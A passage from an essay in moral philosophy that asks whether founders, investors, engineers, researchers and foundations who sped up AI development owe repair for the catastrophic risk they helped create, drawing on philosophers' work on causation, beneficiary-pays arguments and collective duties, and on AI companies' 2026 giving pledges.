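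Barry replies that Sally's claim to compensation is no weaker just because more people than necessary poisoned her. The group owes it, which in practice means its members do, and he finds it hard to see how they could owe it unless each had acted wrongly. This last step is doubtful, because people sometimes owe compensation for acts that were not wrong, as a case about a ship will show. But the case for repair requires only that each of the ten owes something, and it would be very odd if the waste of ten people left Sally's family with a weaker claim than the waste of five.

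The AI case differs from the river case. All ten loads went into the river, but the rival company that would have built the dangerous model never built it. Barry also describes a case like this, in which Jill shoots Bob, and Andy's shot would have hit him if she had missed. Jill has harmed Bob, and she cannot pass the blame to Andy.

Bob, however, is dead, whereas AI has so far only created a risk. Ruth plausibly owes something for that risk even if a rival would have built her model in the same month, though less than if she had made the difference herself. The world would then be in no more danger than it would have been without her. But if that meant she had nothing to repair, the same would be true of her rival and every other company at the frontier, and none of them would owe anything for a risk they had all helped create. If Ruth does owe something in this case, the formula in the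 previous section understates it, because it counts only the risk a person added.

Few contributors can claim to have made no difference. If OpenAI brought large language models forward by about a year, the fact that a rival would have built them a year later doesn't excuse OpenAI for that year, only for the time after it.

### How much each person contributed

In *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) discuss a river where it takes ten units of a chemical to wipe out a species of fish. Company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one. The fish would have survived if either company had held back, so if responsibility depended only on whether an act was necessary, the two would be equally responsible. That seems wrong. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs conclude that responsibility depends on how close each act came to being enough by itself.

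Their measure also keeps a polluter's responsibility from shrinking when others pollute too. If company A dumps ten units, enough to kill the fish, it is no less responsible because a second or third company also dumps ten. Otherwise a polluter could reduce its responsibility by persuading other companies to pollute.

Some philosophers have the opposite intuition about voting. To them, someone who votes for the winner seems less responsible when the result is 11–0 than when it is 6–5. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest that behaviour seems normal and is harder to resist when everyone does it, which may be a partial excuse. An engineer who joined the AI industry when every leading company was racing might use that excuse, but it applies less to the people who started the race.

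Being easy to replace can still reduce a person's contribution. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, discusses a dealer who sells a gun to a man, knowing that he wants to kill someone. The killer's free choice to shoot doesn't erase the dealer's part, because the sale was one of several events that together led to the death. Kaiserman measures the size of each part roughly like this:

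contribution of an event = chance of the harm given that event ÷ the sum of those chances for all the contributing events

Suppose two people helped the killer. One sold him the gun, in a town where guns are easy to buy. The other told him where the victim was hiding, which nobody else knew. Suppose also that the chance of a death was 10% given the sale and 90% given the tip-off. If we leave out the killer's own contribution, the dealer's is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, and the informer's is 90%. If guns were scarce and the victim easy to find, these figures might be reversed.

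An investor who puts money into an AI company when others are waiting to invest is like the dealer in a town full of guns. Someone with a rare ability to make very large training runs work is more like the informer. Nobody has estimated these chances for real contributors, so nobody can use the formula to work out what they owe. But it does show how someone can be easy to replace and still have contributed something.

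How responsible a person is also differs from how much they should pay. Ten people may each be fully responsible for a death, but together they do not owe ten times the compensation. Jubb would divide the cost by contribution, so a factory that produced 20% of the waste would pay 20% of the cost. If it had to pay more, it could complain, as a bystander could, that it was paying for something outside its control. Barry is less sure. He thinks it would be fairest for everyone who poisoned Sally to pay an equal share, but he doubts that Susan would owe only a tiny fraction if nobody could collect from the others.

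This is a practical problem for AI, because many contributors will deny that they owe anything. If Ruth's share of the repair is 1%, she could fairly complain about also having to cover for those who refuse. But if she doesn't, the work is either left undone or falls to people like Daniel, who did nothing to speed up AI and has a better complaint than she does. It seems reasonable that Ruth owes her own share first and should then take on some of the rest before bystanders do, up to a limit she can bear.

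### Recklessness, honest mistakes and justified harm

Four hypothetical researchers each publish a method that brings powerful AI forward by a month. The reckless one expected this and did not care. The negligent one never thought about it, though a careful person would have. The well-meaning one thought hard and concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that publishing would make AI safer. The justified one knew that publishing would add some risk, and was right to think that the good it did outweighed that risk.

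The law usually extends the duty of repair beyond those who are blameworthy because they were reckless or negligent. Steel notes in *Culpability and Compensation* that English courts hold learner drivers to the standard of a reasonably experienced driver, so a learner may have to pay for a crash despite doing their best. In Jubb's example, you leave your dog in the garden for an hour, and it digs under the fence and tears up the neighbour's washing. You weren't wrong to keep a dog or to go out, but you should pay for the washing.

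Steel explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promise to finish building a house by Monday and fail, you still have a reason to finish it on Tuesday, even if the delay was not your fault. The reason not to damage other people's things works the same way, and it applies to all damage, not just careless damage. If you damage something, the reason remains, and paying compensation is the closest you can now come to doing what it required.

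On Gardner's view, the well-meaning researcher owes repair. Steel points out that this view is demanding, because people can have duties even when they had no evidence of danger or no ability to avoid it. Jubb would excuse people who had no real control over what they contributed. Contributors who worried about catastrophe before they joined an AI company can't easily plead ignorance, though they may have misjudged the danger badly.

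The classic case of justified harm is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm arose. By ten at night the wind was blowing at 50 miles per hour, and no tug could tow the ship away. The crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced each rope that broke or wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage to it.

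The court agreed that leaving would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good judgement. It made the shipowner pay anyway, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". It compared the crew to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he can. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the storm had carried the ship into another dock, because nobody would have chosen the damage.

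Two judges dissented. They thought that anyone who builds a dock and makes contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms, and that it should not matter whether the crew used new ropes. This reasoning does little to help AI companies, because it relies on the dock owner having agreed to let the ship moor there, and most of the people AI puts at risk have made no such agreement.

The justified researcher is much like the shipowner, since both knowingly harmed others for the sake of something more valuable. But the shipowner was saving his own property. A founder who started a careful AI company to protect everyone from careless ones might feel more like someone who pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a town. The court said that when the public needs private property in an emergency, the owner must be compensated, and it seems fair for the public to pay. So if a founder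 acted purely for the public good, the public should perhaps share the cost of repair. Founders who also became very rich have a weaker claim to that help.

Blame may still affect how much someone owes, or which excuses they can use. Steel describes how courts sometimes refuse to let a fraudster argue that the victim would have lost the money anyway. In Germany, a patient normally has to prove that a doctor's negligence caused their injury, but if the negligence was gross, the doctor has to prove that it didn't. If morality works similarly, a reckless founder cannot use the claim that a rival would have built the same model, while a careful founder can at least offer it in mitigation.

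### What to do when the contribution is uncertain

Almost no one who helped speed up AI knows how much difference they made. If they owed repair only after someone had proved how much, they might never owe any.

Barry considers uncertainty about contribution in the case of poverty. Courts demand strong evidence because holding someone liable by mistake is a serious matter. He thinks people working out their own moral responsibilities should use a lower standard and err in favour of those in desperate need. In his view, even people who only suspect they may have contributed substantially should do something about it. One can add that contributors are judging their own case, and can easily find reasons for doubt when accepting responsibility would be expensive.

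Barry wants to err in favour of people in desperate need, so under his rule some people will pay for repair they do not owe. That is easy to accept when the payment goes to the very poor, because a mistaken donation still helps someone who badly needs it. But Ruth's choice has people in desperate need on both sides, because she would be taking the money from donations that help the very poor. If it turns out she owes nothing, 1,800 people may die whom mosquito nets would have saved.

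A donor can let the strength of the duty depend on the evidence, whereas a court has to find for one side or the other. If Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that she added substantially to the risk, she could give the duty about 30% of the weight it would have if she were certain. This keeps the most valuable part of Barry's rule, that a serious suspicion should count for something. It also gives her less reason than his rule does to take money away from the nets.

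### The good that contributors did

Contributors often point to the good that came with the acceleration. There are two versions of this defence, and they don't work equally well.

A contributor may not owe repair if they also made AI safer. If Ruth's company brought powerful AI forward by a month but also made every company more careful, it might have reduced the risk overall. The benefit directly offsets the harm because it protects the same people from the same danger. If the benefit is larger, Ruth has made nobody less safe and owes no repair. Karnofsky defends the OpenAI grant this way. But this defence needs evidence, and Ruth cannot simply assume that her company's safety work reduced the risk by more than its speed increased it.

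The timing of a person's good work also matters. If Ruth sped up AI in 2020 and funded useful safety research in 2025, she owed repair in 2020 and has since made some or all of it. She should count the research as repair, not as evidence that she never owed any.

The other version is that AI will bring medical advances, and that getting them sooner saves lives. Roughly five million people die in the world each month. If powerful AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, bringing it forward by a month would save about 500,000 people. On the earlier assumption that each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, losing that month would add nearly 7 million expected deaths, far more than the medical advances would prevent. The two would balance if each lost year added only about 0.075 of a percentage point. Nobody knows the true figure, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be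 born later if there were no catastrophe.

If the benefits of speeding up AI outweigh the harms, speeding it up may have been right, but the people who helped may still owe repair. The crew of the Reynolds were right to stay because the ship was worth more than the damage to the dock, but the owner still had to pay for that damage. Ross makes the same point about promises. If you break a promise in order to help someone in distress, you may have done what you should, but you still ought to make it up to the person you let down.

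Steel suggests why it can be fair to make people pay for damage they were allowed to cause. It would be monstrous to expect someone to die rather than damage another person's property. But if they didn't have to pay for the damage, the owner's interests would count for nothing. Letting them do the damage and then making them pay gives some weight to both people's interests.

The defence is stronger when the people at risk are also the people who benefit. A patient who gains more from an operation than they lose has little to complain about. Someone with an incurable cancer may be in a similar position with AI, since they could reasonably welcome a small extra risk of catastrophe in exchange for a treatment this year. But a healthy child would gain much less from getting a treatment a month early, and has a whole life to lose. Because the same acceleration affects both, a large total benefit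 does not settle what a contributor owes the child.

A contributor would owe nothing if they had no part in creating the risk, could not have known about it, or had already made up for it. They might also owe nothing if everyone they put at risk had agreed to it or could expect to gain more than they lost. But they could still owe repair even if contributing was the right decision.

### Four contributors

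Ruth, the founder, meets most of the conditions. She chose to start her company when she could have done something else, she believed that AI might be dangerous, and she had the power to decide how fast the company moved. She can also pay. She doesn't know how much her company sped AI up, but she has good grounds to suspect that the effect was substantial. If a rival would have taken the company's place, she owes less, but probably still something. Her best defence is that the company made AI safer overall. Unless she has good evidence for that, she should assume that she owes repair.

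An early funder of Ruth's company could have declined to invest with almost no sacrifice, and the founders' own choices do not cancel the investment's effects. How much the funder owes depends mainly on how scarce the money was. If Jaan Tallinn is right that Anthropic's founders would have raised as much without him, his money contributed little. FTX's much larger investment probably contributed more. A funder who invested to make the company safer has less to be ashamed of, but the money still bought just as much computing power.

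A capabilities engineer, whose job is to make models more powerful, might have brought AI forward by an hour. On the same assumption about risk as before, that hour would add about 9,000 expected deaths, even though it sounds as trivial as Mary's drive in the desert. If the next applicant would have done 99% as much, the engineer personally added about 90, which is still a great many. The assumed risk may be far too high, but the example shows that a small share of an enormous harm can be large. Saving 9,000 people with mosquito nets would cost about $50 million, which no ordinary engineer could afford, so Jubb's condition about ruin would set the limit. The engineer may owe a serious part of what they can spare, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to keep giving until they have made up for all the harm.

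The hardest case is a safety researcher whose method turned out to be commercially useful, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other people decided to build products with it, which reduces the researcher's responsibility but doesn't remove it. The method may also have made models safer, and if researchers owed repair whenever a company found a use for their work, some would stop doing safety research. Much depends on what the researcher could have foreseen. Jubb thinks contributors are liable only if people generally recognise that the kind of thing they did can lead to the kind of harm that followed. Everyone knows that waste in a river can poison people, but in 2017 it was much less obvious that training AI on human preferences would help to set off a commercial race, so those who developed the method then may owe little or nothing. A researcher who publishes something similar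 today has seen what happened after ChatGPT. Publishing might still be right, but if it speeds AI up, the researcher will have knowingly accepted the harm, as the crew of the Reynolds did.

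## Whether profits from AI add a duty, and limit donors' choice of cause

Ruth helped create a risk, and she also got rich from it. Many people feel that someone who made a fortune from a dangerous technology owes more than someone who did the same work for an ordinary salary. Profit might create a duty of its own, even for people who contributed nothing to the risk. It might also limit what Ruth may do with the money.

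### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who profit from a wrong owe something to its victims, even if they did not commit it. Philosophers have used it mainly to ask who should pay for climate change and colonial injustice, where many of the people who did the damage are dead. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, compares it with strict liability, under which people, like the learner driver in the previous section, answer for harm they cause even when they are not at fault.

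In Couto's main example, Elisabeth pushes Betty into the road, and Adam, who is riding his motorcycle carefully, can't avoid hitting her. Elisabeth then leaves the country. Betty misses an interview for a job she would have got, so Jennifer gets it instead. Adam and Jennifer are both blameless, but Adam owes Betty something under strict liability, and Jennifer does under the beneficiary-pays principle. Couto thinks both principles rest on the idea that a blameless person can acquire a duty from their place in a chain of events, Adam because he helped to cause Betty's injury and Jennifer because she gained from it.

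A link to a wrong does not always create a duty to its victims. Suppose Lisa throws a stone that damages Anna's garden and Leïla's, and Leïla then finds a piece of gold worth just enough to cover her own damage and trouble. Leïla owes Anna nothing, because she is no better off than before the stone was thrown.

Couto replies to the objection that it is unfair to give Jennifer a duty because of something she didn't do. She says we already accept some duties that don't arise from our own actions, such as the duty to help a stranger when it takes little sacrifice. She adds that beneficiaries choose to keep a benefit even if they didn't choose to receive it. This fits shareholders well, because they can sell their shares and give away the proceeds whenever the market is open.

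A harder objection is that the principle seems to pick out victims arbitrarily. Why should Jennifer help Betty, when someone else may have worse injuries and nobody to pay for them? Ruth could likewise ask why she should fund AI safety instead of work on malaria. One popular answer is that leaving the victim to bear the whole cost would be unfair. Couto rejects this answer because it doesn't explain why the beneficiary in particular should pay. Everyone born on the same day as the victim, or society as a whole, could pay instead.

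Couto's own answer is that benefiting from a wrong connects a person to that particular wrong. In her example, terrorists decide to post cheques for €10,000 to ten random people if they injure enough victims, and you receive one. Couto expects you to feel that you owe the victims at least part of the money. She thinks you would feel that you owed them a strong justification for keeping it even if you had good moral grounds, such as a plan to give it to the poorest people in society.

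That example supports a special connection between beneficiary and victim, but it doesn't show how much the beneficiary owes. Couto considers the reply that a beneficiary might owe the victim only regret. She argues that this would still differ from a bystander's regret, because the beneficiary must express it to the victim and will see part of her own life differently. A donor could accept all of this and still owe no money. People who think that Adam owes Betty something have a strong reason to think that Jennifer does too, but Couto's conclusion depends on that premise, so those who would excuse Adam can reject it.

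### Profits from a harm that has not happened

Couto writes only about people who innocently benefit from an injustice that has already happened. Ruth is not an innocent beneficiary, because she took part, and the catastrophe she may have made more likely has not happened. Applying the principle to AI therefore extends it beyond Couto's cases in two ways.

The term "innocent beneficiary" fits other people better than it fits Ruth. A founder's heir might be one, and so might a cook whom the company paid partly in shares. Even Daniel might be one, if his pension fund owns AI stocks. Profit therefore separates contributors from everyone else less clearly than contribution does, although Daniel's gain would be tiny compared with Ruth's.

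People who profited from AI might owe something even if no catastrophe has happened. Suppose a man bets £10,000 that he will load one of a revolver's six chambers, point it at a sleeping stranger and pull the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger sleeps on. The man gives his winnings to his sister, who later learns where they came from. It seems wrong for her to keep the money, even though nobody got hurt. So imposing a serious risk on someone can be a wrong in itself, and people can benefit from that wrong.

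But it isn't clear whom the sister should pay. Most defenders of the beneficiary-pays principle want to compensate victims, and the stranger has lost nothing. Others think the money is tainted and she should give it up whether or not anyone needs compensation. Couto thinks her argument favours this beneficiary-centred version. If Couto is right, the sister has a duty to give the money away, but she could give it to a hospital. Likewise, someone with tainted AI money could meet the duty by buying mosquito nets.

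AI differs from the revolver because the danger isn't over. The people at risk are still alive, and the money could help protect them, which would be much better for them than compensation, since nobody can compensate the dead. This is probably the best argument for spending AI profits on AI safety, but it depends on showing that creating the risk was a wrong. Most defenders of the principle apply it only to harm caused by injustice. If a founder sped up AI for good reasons and wronged nobody, people who profited from her work would owe nothing under the usual form of the principle. The founder herself might still owe repair, as the owner of the steamship Reynolds did.

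It also matters how much of the profit came from wrongdoing. Customers pay AI companies for useful products, and a more cautious company would have had customers too. If one of Ruth's shareholders made $10 million, but would have made $7 million if the company had never taken an unjustified risk, only $3 million came from wrongdoing. Nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure for any AI company.

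Profit can increase how much Ruth must give away without increasing how much she must give to AI safety. Suppose her remedial debt, the repair she owes for her contribution, is $50 million, and she made $200 million from the wrongful part of her company's work. Adding the two would count the same money twice, because she can use the profits to pay for the repair. If the aim is only to make things right for the people at risk, she owes $50 million, and the profits matter because they let her afford it. If the money is also tainted, she should give up all $200 million, but only $50 million has to go to repair, and she could spend the other $150 million on nets.

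### Cordelli's case against donors' discretion

Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy* that donors have no discretion over wealth they hold only because institutions are unjust. Her argument, which she puts as "Debtors cannot be choosers", begins with ownership. If you are holding money that belongs to your neighbour, you have no right to give it to somebody you like better.

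Cordelli describes an injustice in which governments spend too little on schools and health care. The rich then pay less tax than they should and buy both services privately, while the poor go without. The rich have gained from a system that harms the poor, so she argues that they owe the poor repair. She adds that citizens of a democracy can be liable for what their government does in their name, even if they gained nothing and voted against it.

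On this view, donors should set aside their personal reasons for favoring a cause, including those drawn from their identity or life history. They should try to bring their fellow citizens as close as possible to what justice requires, starting with people who lack things that can't wait, such as primary education and maternal care. The recipients don't choose the form of repayment either. In a later book chapter, *The Duties of Private Donors*, Cordelli calls the duty "transitional", because public institutions should eventually take it over.

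Cordelli objects to donors choosing causes by preference. Her objection doesn't rule out Ruth's reason to fund AI safety, even though that reason also comes from Ruth's life history. Ruth's reason is a debt, and she can't ignore it because it arises from her own history.

Cordelli's argument still doesn't favour AI safety, because the debt she describes doesn't depend on AI. Daniel owes as much as Ruth does if he has gained as much from low taxes, even though one fortune came from AI and the other from garden centres. The argument doesn't lead directly to mosquito nets either, because she is writing about duties to fellow citizens, and most of the families who need nets live in other countries. To include them, a donor would need a further argument that rich countries have wronged people abroad.

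To cover AI wealth, the argument needs a different failure by governments, most obviously weak regulation. A just government might have required AI companies to test their models more thoroughly, to insure against disasters or to wait before releasing anything dangerous. If companies avoided the expense and delay because the rules were too weak, their shareholders kept the savings while everyone else bore the risk. Someone making this case would have to show that fair rules would have been stricter, which many people in the industry dispute, and that a good part of the profits came from the lack of such rules. They would also have to include foreigners among those owed, since an AI catastrophe would not be confined to one country.

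Even then, Ruth would have two debts, one to citizens who go without basic services and one to everyone her company put at risk. Cordelli would have her pay first for the basic goods that can't wait. Safety research can't wait either, because it is useless after a catastrophe, but a woman without maternal care is already suffering the harm that Cordelli wants donors to repair. Cordelli defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, and it is debatable whether a risk is a setback before anything goes wrong.

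If the problem is weak rules, the best repair might be to improve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks that citizens' main obligation is to bring about just institutions and that private giving is second best. Applied to AI, his view would favour funding campaigns for regulation over technical research.

Cordelli's ban on personal preference would matter here, because founders who still own shares have a selfish reason to prefer charities that won't slow their company down. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her organisation. If Ruth owes repair, she should be willing to fund the most effective form of it, even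 if that would make her own shares less valuable.

Some suitable recipients might also refuse her money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality.

### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, plans his donations before he makes any profit. In his exchange with Remmelt Ellen, he described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His first reason, discussed earlier, is that prominent AI founders can raise the money without him. His second is that he gives more when he is richer. His third is that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

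The last reason can be a strong one. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if it advances quickly. Tallinn could buy AI shares that will be worth $10 million in the fast case and nothing in the slow one, or an ordinary fund that will be worth $5 million either way. Both are worth $5 million on average. Counting the good that a dollar does in the slow case as one unit, the expected results are:

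- AI shares: 0.5 × 10 million × 3 = 15 million units.
- Ordinary fund: (0.5 × 5 million × 3) + (0.5 × 5 million × 1) = 10 million units.

The shares do 50% more good for the same average amount of money. The advantage shrinks if each extra dollar for safety does less good than the one before, and it could disappear if the investment itself makes AI advance faster.

Ellen objected mainly that investing signals approval, the worry that had made Tallinn hesitate over Anthropic. Investing can also make it socially harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn noted that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, have tended to follow similar policies. This strengthens Ellen's objection, because other investors could replace their money, but the approval of several of the best-known people who worry about AI is much harder to replace.

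Ellen suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. That would take little effort and let engineers see his doubts, but it wouldn't answer the larger question of whether the safety work he has paid for outweighs the development and competition he may have encouraged. Tallinn accepted that he doesn't know, and said that people who advise on his grants often discuss whether a project does more good than harm.

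If his investments make little difference, he has little to repair, and most of his donations are simply good deeds. They count as repair only to the extent that he is wrong about being replaceable, so the policy might work well as a hedge against that mistake.

Planning to repair a harm is better than not planning to, but it doesn't make the harm acceptable. If the owner of the Reynolds had set aside $500 before the storm, he would still have owed the dock's owner the same amount. Similarly, you can't break your neighbour's window for fun just because you have the cash to replace it. An investor who arranges in advance to pay for safety also can't plead ignorance, because they have foreseen that the company might be dangerous, whereas some people who repair a harm afterwards could not have known about it.

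The strongest argument for planned repair is that it can prevent the harm altogether. If an investment adds one unit of risk and the donations remove three, together they make everyone safer. But a company can spend an investor's money as soon as it arrives, while the investor may wait years to sell and donate, and other people bear the extra risk in the meantime. Tallinn said his giving has depended partly on how much of his wealth he could turn into cash.

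The profits may also never come. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic while his Future Fund promised grants to charities, some of which worked on AI safety. After FTX collapsed, charities lost promised money and some had to return grants they had received, according to Transformer. By then Anthropic already had the investment and could spend it. A donor who takes planned repair seriously would set aside some money when investing and keep it in something other than AI shares.

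### How much money there is, and what the donors say it is for

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 greatly increased the money at stake in these questions. Its seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the offer price of $83, the 80% they have pledged to give away is worth about $112 billion, three times the figure from early 2026. However, the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

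Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares. The company matches longer-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' gifts one to one, and about half of its staff take part. It has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

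| Source of money | Approximate value | When it can reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Most of it up to a year after the share sale, if they keep their word |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
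| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Already making grants |

The Anthropic figures use the offer price, and those for employees and the match are adjusted from TechCrunch estimates that Canelakes reports. The OpenAI figure is for the end of 2025, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 2.5 cents for every $100 it held. These sums are far larger than existing spending on AI safety. One percent of the Anthropic founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient Giving estimates all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

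Most of this has only been promised so far. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, calling the Public Benefit Fund "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act. Anthropic owns the fund through a limited-liability company, so, unlike a foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out at least 5% a year. The founders can also keep much of their power. Sataua reports that each of them could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to vote the company's controlling share.

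Dario Amodei comes close to describing the founders' pledge as a duty. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as writing that wealthy people have "an obligation to help solve this problem". But the problem he meant was the concentration of wealth, and he gave the obligation to rich people in general, so it would also apply to those whose money didn't come from AI.

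The other founders' comments are less about duty. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan remembers discussing with Dario Amodei, on a car journey when both were doctoral students, which charitable causes "could do the most good". That is the agent-neutral question donors usually ask. Daniela Amodei told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that she expected the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity around the world. In June, Fortune (2026) reported her view that the founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run.

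Anthropic comes closest to repair when it discusses jobs. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the Public Benefit Fund might address, and says the company might pay "specific populations" directly. If Anthropic paid people who had lost their jobs to Claude, it would be compensating them for a harm it had helped to cause. But the company doesn't describe this as a debt, and unemployment is not the catastrophe its founders have warned about. It plans to keep its safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

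The OpenAI Foundation has three programmes: curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI, and helping charities and communities benefit from it. The resilience programme is meant partly to reduce AI's risks. In September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, to its board, where he helps oversee its giving. That month, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, about three times what the foundation gave to all causes in 2025. The paper justified the grants on the grounds that the data has public value but no single institution has enough reason to pay for it.

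No donor in these statements calls the money repair for having made an AI catastrophe more likely. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna came closer to the beneficiary-centred view when they said they had moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but they did not say that the money had to go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker they founded, still funds AI safety, but Pollard reports that in July 2026 it also raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, which will go towards global aid.

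## Whether communities and foundations owe repair

If a foundation can owe repair in the way that Ruth might, Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI could be a reason to move some of its $1 billion for GiveWell to AI safety. Some people go further and accuse a whole community, such as effective altruists or everyone who worries about AI safety, of having sped AI up together. A duty of repair might therefore belong to an organisation, to a loose community, or to each member separately. If it belonged to the whole community, it might fall even on members who don't share Ruth's history and have only ever paid for mosquito nets.

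### Groups that can decide and groups that can't

The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, sorts groups by how they make decisions:

- A collective has a procedure for making decisions, can weigh moral reasons when it uses that procedure, and gives its members roles in carrying the decisions out. Her example is the United Kingdom, with its parliament, ministries and courts. Coefficient Giving is a collective too.
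- The members of a coalition share a goal and tend to help each other reach it, but they have no such procedure. Her example is conservatives in Britain and America. Effective altruists seem to fit here.
- A combination is any other set of people or organisations. Her example is the "international community". Everyone who has ever worked for a frontier AI company would be another, since many of them were trying to beat each other.

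Collins thinks that the only groups with duties of their own are collectives, meaning groups that can make decisions. A duty is something to take into account when deciding what to do, so a group that can't make decisions can't have one. Effective altruism has charities, conferences and a forum, but nobody can accept a duty of repair on its behalf, work out what each member should contribute, or declare the duty fulfilled. One member compared the movement to a city with no architect and no elections, where the work follows the billionaires' money. If that is accurate, the power to make repair belongs to particular donors and organisations, and it would be better to address them directly.

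Some philosophers think Collins is too strict. Bill Wringe argues that a group without a decision procedure can have a duty if its members share a sense that "we" have the duty together. Bölek, in *How Social Movements Bear Collective Duties*, agrees that a procedure is unnecessary and thinks social movements are the clearest example of groups that have duties without one. But effective altruists disagree about whether they sped up AI and whether doing so was a mistake, so they would probably fail Wringe's test too.

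Virginia Held offers another argument for holding a community responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). She thinks that when strangers watch someone being beaten and could have stopped it together, we can blame them as a group for failing to organise. Effective altruists could likewise have set up a body to agree on rules about investing in AI companies or working for them. But it is harder to blame them for not doing so. Held's strangers could all see the victim, whereas in 2017 many thoughtful people believed that joining OpenAI would make the world safer.

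Even on Collins's view, members of a loose community may have duties. Each may have to respond to what the others do, aiming for a result that only the group can bring about. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, Collins adds that people may have to take steps towards forming an organisation that can do what none of them can do alone. But these duties depend on what people are able to do, so an outsider with the same abilities could have them too. They don't give an effective altruist the reason Ruth has, which comes from what she did.

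### A foundation with a new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that "our mission remains the same", and its *The Story Behind Our New Name* said that its core approach and values would not change. The new name makes no difference to any repair it owes.

Many of the staff have changed too, but organisations routinely outlast their members. A football club is still the same club after it has replaced every player. This continuity lets a foundation make promises that its future staff will keep and take credit for what its former staff achieved. If Coefficient Giving can claim ten years of AI safety grants as its own record, the OpenAI grant is part of that record too.

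In an interview with Stanford PACS after the organisation changed its name, its co-founder Cari Tuna regretted that "we were slow to act" on lead poisoning, which her foundation had identified as a possible cause to fund in 2019. She didn't say that the delay created a debt, but she treated it as a mistake by the same organisation.

An earlier change makes it less clear who would owe repair for the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017, three months after the grant. GiveWell sold assets and transferred staff to a new company that would continue the project's operations. If a debt always stayed with the original organisation, GiveWell might owe repair for speeding up AI, although its own work was on global aid.

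It makes more sense for the duty to pass to the organisation that took over the project, along with its staff and way of making decisions. But the original owner can't always escape the duty. Otherwise, a mining company could sell its mines to a new firm with hardly any money and leave nobody to clean up a poisoned river. So the successor should pay first, and the original owner may have to pay whatever the successor can't. Coefficient Giving has plenty of money, so GiveWell is unlikely to have to pay.

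How much Coefficient Giving owes, if anything, depends on whether the grant did more harm than good, which nobody knows. It can't avoid the question by saying somebody else made the important decisions, just as a dealer who sold a killer his gun can't. *The duality of shared responsibility* (Nollkaemper, 2018) describes an international case over East Timor in which Australia's part depended on Indonesia's. A dissenting judge thought Australia could not "divert responsibility from itself" by pointing to Indonesia's primary role.

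If the foundation owes repair, its staff don't each have to pay a share of it from their savings. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, thinks that members of a collective must use their roles to push it towards doing its duty, and then do their part in carrying it out. Someone whom Coefficient Giving hired last year to work on malaria might have to argue for repair when it discusses its budget. The chief executive would have to do much more, even if he had opposed the grant, because he has more power over what happens next.

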